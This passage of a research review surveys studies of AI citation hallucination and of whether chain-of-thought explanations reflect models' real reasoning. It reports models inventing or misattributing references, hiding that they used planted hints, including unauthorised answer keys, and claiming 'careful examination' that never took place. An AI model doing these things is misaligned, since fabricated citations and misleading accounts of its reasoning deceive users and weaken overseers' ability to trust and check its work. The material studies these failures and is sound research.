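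The rate was about a ninth as high in the final version of o1. OpenAI (2024) ran the same number of prompts for the December system card and found 43 intentional hallucinations (0.04%). Requests for references were still the main cause. In one example, a user asked for papers on X-ray detectors, and OpenAI could not find the first paper that the model listed. OpenAI says the chain of thought suggests that the model knew it couldn't find references, but in the printed extract the model only says that it will provide references and begins listing them.

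For GPT-5, OpenAI monitored conversations representative of real use and counted every kind of deception. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3 and 2.1% from GPT-5's reasoning model. These figures can't be compared with those for o1, because the prompts and categories changed. The drop from o3 to GPT-5 is more meaningful, since OpenAI monitored both the same way. OpenAI also tested this monitor more thoroughly, and estimated that 81% of the responses it flagged were deceptive and that it caught 84% of all deceptive responses.

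The only category in which GPT-5 did worse than o3 was deciding not to cite sources when its instructions required them. In many of these cases, there was no relevant source to cite. OpenAI's later card for GPT-5.4 Thinking adds a test called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", a behaviour the company had already found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. Leaving out a required citation breaks an instruction but usually does less harm than inventing one, because the reader can see that the source is missing.

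## What search tools fix and what they leave

A model that can search doesn't have to remember a reference, because it can copy one from a document in its prompt. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, showed eleven models the titles and abstracts of 30 real papers at a time and asked for a short article citing up to ten of them. No model averaged more than 1.2% invented references per prompt. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the eleven, invented 21.3% of its references when Topaz and colleagues made it rely on memory. The two tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but providing real documents clearly removes most of the fabrication. It does much less to ensure that a cited document supports the sentence that cites it, or that the model got the sentence from that document.

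### How a system produces a cited answer

Magesh, Surani and colleagues describe the usual design in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). Software first searches a collection of documents, either by keywords or by looking for passages similar in meaning to the question. It then puts the best matches into the model's prompt alongside the question, and the model writes an answer. If a user asks when the US Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, such a system can retrieve the year from a legal database.

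*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) compares the ways systems attach citations. Some systems write the answer and then look for documents that support it. Others retrieve documents before writing, but add the citations in a separate search afterwards. Under either design, a citation can't show where the answer came from. A model can also write the citation markers as it writes the answer. Those citations may reflect the documents it used, but nothing guarantees that they do.

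Errors can enter at every step:

| Step | What can go wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | The search misses the right document and returns one that sounds similar | An irrelevant or unsupported citation |
| Reading | The model reverses a finding or confuses who said what | An unsupported citation |
| Writing | The model answers from memory | An unsupported citation if the document disagrees, or a supported one that misstates where the answer came from |
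| Citing | The model picks the wrong document, or makes up a link | An unsupported citation or a nonexistent link |

### Real cases cited for the wrong law

Magesh and colleagues tested three research tools sold to American lawyers, whose makers had advertised them as avoiding hallucinations. They registered 202 questions in advance, ran them in spring 2024 and graded every answer by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source for something the source doesn't support. Incomplete answers were refusals or correct answers without citations. The last column is calculated from the others:

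| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the fourth column only because it so often failed to give a full answer.

Magesh and colleagues don't count invented cases separately, but there were probably few. None of the 20 hallucinations they print from the three tools relies on a nonexistent case. The closest is a Westlaw answer that cites a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. Invented cases may still have been possible, since Magesh and colleagues mention that another reviewer reported in 2024 that Lexis+ AI had cited cases dated 2025.

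More typically, Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court case *Robers v. United States* for a rule that was the opposite of what the court held. When asked about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI named a real case that a different judge had decided. LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", and the link led to a real case. Magesh and colleagues argue that such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer has to read the case to notice them.

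Better search would fix only some of these hallucinations. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, often when the tool had found the right material. The test questions were deliberately hard and the products have changed since, so the percentages are weak evidence of what lawyers encounter today.

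### Links that work and claims that fail

More recent studies cover assistants that search the web and deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested about 23,000 links from ten such systems in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. They classed a dead link as hallucinated if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links were dead and 3% to 13% met their test for hallucination. They call these figures lower bounds, partly because they didn't count pages that block automated visitors. But their method also counts real pages that disappeared without being archived as hallucinated, so the true rate could be lower.

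The two deep-research agents hallucinated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the search assistants. Nearly three-quarters of the agents' links came from Google's agent, which hallucinated 13.3% of its links. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than six of the eight search assistants, so deep research doesn't have to produce more invented links. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited.

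Dead links are also easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 a link-checking tool, the share of dead links fell from 5–16% to below 1%. The much smaller GPT-5 nano used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were still dead.

Unsupported claims are a much bigger problem. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, ran 14 models as deep-research agents and checked whether each link worked, whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. These are six of the models. The middle column is calculated from the other two, on the assumption that no claim with a failed link counted as supported:

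| Model | Link fails | Link works, claim not supported | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.3% | 21.9% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.7% | 39.5% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.8% | 43.0% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.9% | 45.6% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 52.3% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.7% | 60.4% | 38.9% |

Most of the unsupported citations led to a page on the right subject. For GPT-5.4, 93.7% of citations were relevant, so someone who clicked and skimmed would rarely notice a problem. Newer models were not reliably better, as Opus 4.6 did much worse than Opus 4.5.

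The marking was strict. A claim failed if the judge was uncertain, and a citation at the end of a passage had to support every uncited sentence before it, though the model may not have meant it to cover them all. The judge was also a language model, and such judges make many mistakes. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested how well eight of them could tell whether sources supported claims. F1 scores combine the share of supported claims a judge finds with the share of its "supported" verdicts that are correct. The eight judges scored between 0.65 and 0.75, where 1 is perfect.

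*HalluHard* (2026), a separate benchmark, found similar results, at least for the best model. It uses a different automated judge, which fetches the full text of sources, and counts a claim as hallucinated if its reference fails or doesn't support it. On difficult conversations about law, medicine, research and coding, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 still had hallucination rates of around 30% with web search.

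### Why more research can make citations worse

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, an agent could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over 92% of links worked and led to relevant pages at every limit. Onweller and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload, but the experiment didn't control for the number and complexity of claims. A report based on two tool calls probably makes fewer and simpler claims, which are easier to support.

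Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, investigated where errors enter. Many deep-research systems divide the work between agents. A searcher summarises web pages, a researcher turns the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Hirsch and colleagues compared a sample of each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received.

In Nvidia's AI-Q system, errors appeared in 3.8% of extracts from a single page, 62.0% of summaries that combined several pages, and 70.8% of the researcher's notes. An agent made an error if it wrote something its material didn't support, relied on uncited material, or dropped a citation. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. Only about 31% of the orchestrator's errors were claims that its material didn't support, and the rest were citation mistakes. So some of the claims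 that fail a check like Onweller and colleagues' may be true, and another page that the system read may even support them.

Hirsch and colleagues tried telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information and giving it the original extracts instead of the researcher's notes. With these changes, the share of claims supported by their citations rose about 5 percentage points. The study used only 20 research tasks, and its automated labels matched human ones for 76% of 50 sampled sentences.

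### Citations chosen after the answer

A citation can pass all these checks and still misrepresent where the answer came from. Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also influenced what the model wrote. If a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that says so, the text is the same whether the model took the answer from the page or produced it from training and then picked a page that agrees.

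To look for signs of this, they tested Command R+, a model that the company Cohere built for answering from documents. They took a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to a different document without any relevant facts. Then they asked the question again. In the cases where the model repeated the phrase, it cited the altered document:

- 12% of the time if the document was a random one.
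- 57% of the time if the model had judged the document relevant but not cited it.
- 55% of the time if the model had cited the document for something else.

Wallat and colleagues say that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful, but the 57% is a share of planted phrases, not of ordinary citations. Their test shows that a matching phrase is often enough to produce a citation, but not that the answer came from memory.

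Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested that more directly in *Cited but Unused*. They took a date or other number that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, changed it throughout the passages, and asked the question again. For a question about who plays Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*, they changed the film's date from 1977 to 1952, but Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, still wrote 1977 and cited three of the passages. The date must have come from memory, since the passages no longer contained it. The original passages did, so anyone who checked a citation to them would have found the right date and had no reason to suspect that the model hadn't used them.

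The same model did rely on its sources in other cases. When the researchers changed the date of the first iPhone to 1967, it answered 1967.

Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims the method could classify came from memory. Within the Qwen family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest, which has 14 billion parameters. Models above 1.5 billion parameters attached citations to 89–100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as to other claims.

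These rates depend on how far the new date is from the original. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the date moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it moved by more than a century. A model may be right to reject an absurd date, so the lower figure is probably a better estimate of how often it ignores its sources. Leaving the original date in a passage's title also roughly doubled the measured rates, a mistake that Abbas and colleagues corrected. Qwen2.5-7B usually followed its sources even when it knew the original answer. It could produce 220 of the original values without any passages, but it followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases.

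Abbas and colleagues found that software for checking whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at identifying claims a model made from memory. Their test used passages altered to contradict the answers, so the checkers should have flagged the mismatch, and their failure to do so is a weakness in the checkers. The paper instead attributes the result to models choosing passages that agree with what they answered from memory. That explanation is plausible for ordinary use, where even a perfect checker would find no mismatch, but it can't account for the test result.

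van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, offer a possible mechanism. They gave Llama-3.1-8B simple questions with either a relevant or an irrelevant document, and copied internal activations from one run into the other. When the question was about the capital of Uganda, the activations at the word "Uganda" had a strong effect on whether the model added a citation. The activations where it produced the answer mattered less. Strengthening the components involved in citing restored over 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers. In this model, the decision to cite seems to depend heavily on whether the same name appears in the question and the document. The study covers only one small model and mostly very simple questions.

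A supporting page is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a claim is true, wherever the model got the claim. Where the claim came from matters most when the model's memory is out of date. Ask Practical Law AI stated that the "undue burden" standard applies in abortion cases, although the Supreme Court had overturned it in 2022. The three articles the tool cited all discussed the reversal. The product's workings are secret, but an answer would look like this if the model wrote it from memory and then added citations on the same topic.

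### What automatic reference checkers catch

Reference checkers are programs that look for fabricated citations in a finished document. A typical one extracts the reference list, splits each entry into title, authors, year and identifier, and searches for the title in indexes such as Crossref, which registers DOIs, and OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research. It then scores how closely the best match resembles the reference. Topaz and colleagues, for example, ignored capitals and punctuation and required a similarity of at least 0.90 out of 1. They also reviewed each match by hand, because an invented title can differ from a real one by only a word or two. Raising the threshold catches more inventions but also rejects more real references that contain typing errors.

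Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five checkers on 104 references that they had verified by hand. Of these, 33 were fabricated or had other problems, such as the wrong authors or a broken DOI:

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Good references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
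| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The references came from only three documents, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. But every tool wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the good references. Badalova and Mayr blame these false flags on incomplete records, gaps in the indexes and errors in extracting references from PDFs. HalluCiteChecker searches only arXiv and two computer science databases, so it is poorly suited to other fields.

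False alarms matter more in a typical paper, where nearly all references are real. If a paper has 40 references and one is fabricated, a tool with RefChecker's error rates would probably catch it, but it would also flag about 20 of the 39 real ones, so an editor would have to check about half the list by hand.

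## Testing stated reasons from the outside

Abbas and colleagues found that models cited passages they hadn't used. They tested this by changing a date in the passages and asking again. Researchers test stated reasons in much the same way, by changing something in the question, seeing whether the answer changes, and checking whether the model's explanation accounts for the difference. This requires no access to a model's internals, so it works on commercial models too.

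### The planted-cue test

In the most common version of the test, a researcher asks a multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint the second time, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a complete account of the answer would mention it. The researcher then counts how often the chain of thought mentions the hint in the cases where the model switched.

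This table shows ten imaginary responses:

| Question | Answer without hint | Hint | Answer with hint | Chain of thought | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | C | Gives the hint as a reason | Yes |
| 2 | B | D | D | Doesn't mention it | Yes |
| 3 | C | A | C | Doesn't mention it | No, the answer didn't change |
| 4 | D | B | B | Doesn't mention it | Yes |
| 5 | B | B | B | Doesn't mention it | No, the model had already chosen B |
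| 6 | C | B | D | Doesn't mention it | No, the model switched to something else |
| 7 | B | A | A | Mentions it, then argues for A on other grounds | Yes |
| 8 | D | C | C | Gives the hint as a reason | Yes |
| 9 | A | D | A | Mentions it and rejects it | No, the answer didn't change |
| 10 | C | D | D | Doesn't mention it | Yes |

Six responses count, and two of them (1 and 8) give the hint as a reason, so the model's faithfulness rate is 33%. If any mention of the hint is enough, response 7 also passes and the rate is 50%. Both rates cover only those six responses, so they don't measure how often the model conceals its reasons in everything it writes. Across all ten responses, the model followed a hint without giving it as a reason in four, and didn't mention the hint at all in three of those.

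The test treats every switch to the hinted answer as caused by the hint, but models sometimes change their answer when asked the same question twice, and some of those changes will match the hint by chance. If the hint is correct, the model may also have solved the problem on its second attempt. *CRoS* (2026), which proposes a way to train models to reason more faithfully, guards against both problems. It uses only wrong hints, on questions the model gets right by itself, and the questions are open-ended so that a chance match is unlikely.

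### How often models mention the hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test for chains of thought in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct choice was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models' chains of thought never mentioned the pattern, and when it led to a wrong answer, they contained detailed arguments for that answer.

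Those early models wrote out their reasoning because they were prompted to. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on two models trained to reason at length. The hints, some correct and some wrong, included a professor's opinion, fake metadata containing the answer, and a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. For the group of hints that included the unauthorised access message, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

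In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to choose them more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Anthropic's example is a question about which of four things increases cancer risk, with a hint pointing to fish. The model argues at length for fish and never mentions the hint. The training rewarded the answer regardless of the reasoning, so it did not encourage the models to mention the hint.

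### Why DeepSeek R1 scores 39% in one study and 75% in another

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. One kind only reordered the options and rarely worked. The other five changed a model's answer in 10,276 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. In the other 3,115 cases, about 10% of all responses to those five kinds of hint, the model followed the hint without acknowledging it.

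Models acknowledged some kinds of hint far more often than others. The rate was lowest (35.5%) when the prompt told them they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. It was 53.9% for a professor's opinion and 79.4% for an answer key obtained through unauthorised access. Young suggests that models may have learned in training to flag ethical problems, but not to admit deferring to someone.

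R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young gives three likely reasons: the hints were more explicit, the model may have been updated, and the judge's criteria for an acknowledgement were broader. Anthropic's use of correct hints may be a fourth reason. A model that switches to the right answer may have worked it out without being influenced by the hint, and would then have no influence to report.

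The choice of judge changed the results for the same responses. Young also scored them with a second method, which accepted any response containing certain phrases and passed the rest to a panel of three models. That method gave a rate of 82.6% overall and 97.3% for the professor hint, compared with the first judge's 53.9% for that hint. Responses like number 7 in the table probably explain much of the gap, because the phrase search would accept a response that mentions the professor and then argues on other grounds.

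Some models' ranks changed a lot between the two methods, although Young describes the ranking as stable. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B rose from seventh of the 12 with the first method to top with the second, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think fell from third to ninth. Seed-1.6-Flash came last with both methods, at just under 40%, so a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), goes too far in concluding that faithfulness is not an objective, measurable property of a model. But a single percentage means little unless the study also explains what its judge accepted.

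People who read only the final answer learn less than these rates suggest. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought referred to the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this gap as suppression. A more ordinary explanation is that the final answer to a multiple-choice question can be very short, which leaves little room for reasons.

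### Whether silence is a false account

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the planted-cue test confuses leaving something out with saying something untrue. In their view, a chain of thought that omits the hint may be incomplete, as any short account must be, but what it does include may still accurately describe how the model reasoned.

Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models on three sets of questions. Under the standard test, at least 80% of the affected chains of thought counted as unfaithful in every combination of model, question set and hint. They then sampled up to 128 responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of several would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 responses would mention it was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B but below 50%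 for the other two models. When the hint was in metadata, or consisted of black squares marking the suggested option, taking more samples made hardly any difference.

They interpret the rise as a sign that the model's explanations are incomplete, reasoning that more samples would not help if it were truly unfaithful. But if a model mentions the hint even occasionally, taking more samples will raise the chance of seeing at least one mention. If every response had a 13% chance of mentioning it, 16 responses would have about a 90% chance of including a mention. Someone who reads a single response would still miss the hint 87% of the time. The results for metadata and black squares also count against the argument, because some influences stay hidden however often the model is asked.

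Zaman and Srivastava also attribute many of these omissions to tight limits on length, although their experiment gave models more attempts rather than longer responses. Anthropic found that unfaithful chains of thought were on average substantially longer than faithful ones, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1.

The objection is stronger against the claim that a chain of thought must be a post-hoc rationalisation if it doesn't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava found that part of a hint's effect can pass through the written reasoning even when the text never mentions it. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, similarly argues that a hint can influence the reasoning as it goes along, so the model does reason its way to the answer, but from a biased starting point. Each step serves some purpose in reaching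 an answer, but mentioning the hint may not. Researchers have to alter the written steps or use probes to find out whether the model had settled on its answer before it began to write.

An explanation that omits what influenced a model's answer can, in practice, be nearly as bad as a false one. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but argue that any notable amount of it is dangerous because people rely on chains of thought as records of how models decide. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, and estimated that 217 depended on treating it as such a record. A doctor who asks why a model recommended a drug, for example, needs to know if the answer came from a remark in the patient's notes, and a sound medical argument that omits the remark won't reveal that.

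Reading a model's stated reasoning more carefully doesn't always show whether it is genuine. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) give an example in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*. Without a hint, Llama 3.1 8B answered E to a maths problem. With a hint pointing to the correct answer, B, it wrote a clean derivation of B and never mentioned the hint. They note that nothing in the text distinguishes this from genuine reasoning. It might be genuine, if the hint only helped the model find the right method.

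They also analysed 1,303 chains of thought that human annotators had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The annotators called 45% of those with wrong answers unfaithful, but only 14% of those with correct answers. Whether the answer was wrong predicted the label at least as well as every automatic measure they tried, except asking another language model to judge. Models may rationalise more when they are wrong, but the labels may partly reflect plausibility, since a bad argument for a wrong answer can look unfaithful even if it accurately describes how the model reached that answer.

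### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

Few real questions come with a hint that gives away the answer. Anthropic acknowledges that its tests were somewhat contrived and that the questions were too easy to require a chain of thought. On harder tasks, a model might have to write down what it relied on. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports some support for this from 11 models. The models followed simple hints without mentioning them at well above the baseline rate, but followed hints that needed computation at close to the baseline rate. But if the models rarely used the harder hints, few cases could show whether they would have mentioned them.

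In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) tested models without hints. They asked pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", with each question in a separate conversation. If X and Y differ in size, exactly one answer should be yes, but models sometimes argued for yes both times or no both times.

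Suppose someone asks a model whether the Loire is longer than the Rhône. It gives 1,006 km for the Loire and 813 km for the Rhône, and answers yes. Asked in another conversation whether the Rhône is longer than the Loire, it gives 1,050 km for the Rhône and answers yes again. Each response looks reasonable by itself, but the two together suggest that the model leaned towards yes and produced figures to fit that answer.

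The study covered 15 models and 29 properties that can be compared, with roughly 4,800 pairs of questions. These are three of the results. The last column is an estimate from the percentages:

| Model | Share of pairs with unfaithful reasoning | Approximate number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13% | 630 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% | 18 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 0.04% | 2 |

R1's 0.37% is compatible with its much worse results on planted hints because the two rates have different denominators. Anthropic's test counted only cases where a hint had swayed R1, and R1's explanation left out the hint in 61% of them. The 0.37% is a share of all question pairs, and in most of those there may have been nothing to sway the model. The low rates still suggest that this particular kind of rationalisation is rare in good reasoning models.

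Earlier versions of the paper reported higher rates, from 3.2% to 19.6%, because some of the questions were ambiguous. A model asked which of two mountains is taller might measure from sea level in one conversation and from the base in the other, and both answers would be defensible. Arcuschin and colleagues inspected the questions by hand in five rounds and improved their filter each time, which lowered the rates to between 0.04% and 13.5%. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining questions are ambiguous. That can't explain GPT-4o-mini's rate, but it could explain a good part of the few cases left for the best models.

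Abstention may lower the rates too, because a model that declines to compare two things has no answer to rationalise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered "unknown" at least once in ten attempts on 27.1% of the questions when its thinking was limited to 1,024 tokens, but on only 6.5% when the limit was 64,000. About 80% of the unfaithful pairs found at the higher limit involved questions that the model had sometimes answered with "unknown" at the lower one.

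Contradictory answers could also be noise. A model with unreliable recall of the Rhône's length might give 813 km in one response and 1,050 km in another without favouring either answer. But Arcuschin and colleagues sampled each question ten times and found that models leaned towards yes or no across groups of similar questions, whereas random errors should go both ways. In some pairs, the model also used the same facts both times but changed its argument, which faulty recall can't explain. This was the only inconsistency in about 18% of unfaithful pairs for the typical model. In about half the pairs, though, only the facts changed. The researchers call their evidence for a hidden bias preliminary, and chance is hard to rule out for a model with two unfaithful pairs.

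The same paper contains a plainer example of a false account, from a test of models on problems from the Putnam, a very difficult university maths competition. One problem asks for which n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried a single set of numbers for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" there were no solutions for any n of 2 or more. The answer was right, but the response contains no such examination. In a fresh conversation, the same model agreed that the step was obviously invalid.

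Such shortcuts tend to recur on the same problems, so they aren't just random slips. When the researchers generated new solutions to problems where they had confirmed a shortcut, 65% contained one, compared with a baseline of 18.8%. The sentence about careful examination is also untrue, or at least describes work that nobody can see, so it can't be excused by saying that models merely leave things out.

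### Changing the circumstance the model credits

When a model gives a reason for a choice, a researcher can change the circumstances and see whether the choice changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this test in *Would This Change Your Answer?* for behaviour found in real conversations. They sample 30 responses to each prompt. A second model looks for something unexpected in the responses, then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

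In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain code containing a function called "randomNum(max, min)", and it gave the wrong range for the function's results in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating model renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 responses. The original names had caused the error, even though they don't affect what the code does.

The researchers also ran this procedure on Qwen3-8B, a small model, with its chain of thought switched on. One user had asked for a story about two shows chosen from a list of 14. The model always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which came first in the list, and the reason in its chain of thought was that the show "was a big hit". When the show was moved to the end of the list, the model picked it in 4 of 30 responses, about as often as if it had chosen two shows at random.

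Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did much the same with the stockings. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that position mattered more than fame, which seems right, although models might also avoid the last item in a list. Putting an obscure show first would help separate the two effects. This case answers both main objections to planted hints, because the prompt came from an ordinary user and the model gave a specific reason that turned out to explain little.

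In a second case, a user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was "the world's first fascist dictator", and the model wrote about a peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. In 27 of the 30, the chain of thought contained nothing about how to portray him. When a fictional name replaced Wilson's, the peace-seeking version appeared only 3 times. So the model's knowledge of the real Wilson had overridden the request, and nobody could have predicted that from its reasoning. These are hand-picked examples, and the study doesn't estimate how common such cases are.

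Karvonen and colleagues also asked models afterwards why they had given an answer. They used 150 cases in which a hint in an exam question had changed the answer, and 150 in which the user's opinion had changed a verdict on a personal dispute. Qwen3-8B gave the hint as its reason 9% of the time and the user's opinion 1% of the time. For a much larger Qwen model, the rates were 38% and 0%.

If only these cases counted, a model that blamed the hint every time would score perfectly. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) therefore requires an explanation to mention a change to the prompt if and only if the change altered the decision. When Karvonen and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to explain the Qwen models' verdicts, it blamed the user's opinion every time, even when the verdict would have been the same without it. Training Qwen3-8B on explanations of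 its own behaviour taught it to blame the user's opinion, but not to recognise when that opinion had mattered. It blamed the opinion in 84% of the cases where it had affected the verdict and 82% of those where it hadn't.

Another way to judge an explanation is to test whether it helps someone predict the model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave five other models a conversation and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Before any special training, adding the original model's explanation did not improve their predictions. The researchers note that another team got better results with models that explained how they had classified tables of data. Karvonen and colleagues' own cases were mostly oddities and mistakes in open-ended conversations, which may be harder to explain.

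Models can also propose the edit themselves. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to rewrite a text, such as a film review, so that their own verdict on it would change. Telling a model to pick out the important words first made its edits smaller and more like the ones people would choose, but less faithful to what drove the verdict. An instruction meant to improve the explanation therefore mainly made it more plausible.

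Karvonen and colleagues also applied a version of Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders to Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each model to predict how edits to a prompt would change its own behaviour, and trained the other model on the same data. Both models improved, but neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. The test covers only two small models, and earlier experiments with planted hints gave conflicting results on whether models have an advantage in predicting themselves.

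## Testing stated reasons from the inside

Planted hints can show that something in a prompt affected an answer, but not whether the model had settled on that answer before it began to reason. To test this, researchers can delete or corrupt a step of the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. They can also use a probe to predict the answer from the model's activations before it has written any reasoning, or alter those activations to push the model towards a different answer and check whether the written reasoning changes to match. Deleting steps works on commercial models, but the other two methods require access to a model's internals, so most of the evidence from them comes from small open models.

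### Deleting one step at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, ran deletion tests on 16 models. They asked each model to think step by step and split its reasoning into sentences. Then they showed it the question again with one sentence of the reasoning missing. If the answer stayed the same, they counted that sentence as unnecessary. They also showed the question with only one sentence of the reasoning, to see whether that was enough to recover the answer.

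Claude Opus 4.6 answered 486 medical exam questions with 93.4% accuracy, writing about six sentences of reasoning per question. Deleting a sentence changed its answer only 1.7% of the time, and a single sentence was enough to recover the answer 88.9% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call such reasoning "decorative". In one example, a man has mottled skin, kidney injury and a raised count of one type of white blood cell two weeks after a heart procedure. The model lists these findings and diagnoses a cholesterol embolism. Deleting a step like the blood count almost never changed the model's answer, even though it looks like an important part of the argument.

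### Why redundant steps give the same result

Deleting a step can also leave the answer unchanged when the reasoning contains another route to it. Suppose a model reaches a diagnosis from the patient's skin and, separately, from a blood test. Deleting either step leaves the other, so the answer stays the same and the deletion test counts both steps as unnecessary, even if the model used both.

Basu and Chakraborty reject this explanation with a calculation that reverses an inequality. If a model has k independent routes to an answer, deleting one step can break at most one of them, so they reason that at most 1/k of deletions should change the answer. When GPT-5.4 judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, deletions changed its verdict 0.1% of the time. They conclude that the model would need at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd. But if 0.1% is at most 1/k, then k is at most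 1,000, and two routes would be enough, because with two complete routes no single deletion should change the answer.

The design of the test also makes low scores likely. The question stays in the prompt, so the model can answer it again. In the medical example, the last step gives the diagnosis and the letter of the answer, and the procedure Basu and Chakraborty describe leaves that step in place when it deletes an earlier one.

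A chain of thought can also be useful even when no single step is essential. On school maths problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 was about 55 percentage points more accurate with written reasoning than without it, yet deleting a step changed its answer only 3.6% of the time. Individual steps mattered more when they pointed in different directions. In made-up reviews with a single clue, deleting a step changed Claude's verdict 3% of the time. This rose to 35% when the clues conflicted, as in a review that praises the story but criticises the acting. Redundancy would produce this pattern, so it may explain many of the low scores.

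Some of the high scores are doubtful too. Deleting a sentence changed the verdict of OpenAI's o4-mini on film reviews 88% of the time, and a single sentence recovered it only 1.6% of the time. There are only two possible verdicts, so random guessing would have recovered about half of them, and the model could still see the review. The software may have failed to find an answer in many responses and counted those as changes. A fault in extracting answers had already given Claude Opus a score of 73% on a news-sorting task, and the score fell to 3.5% after a correction.

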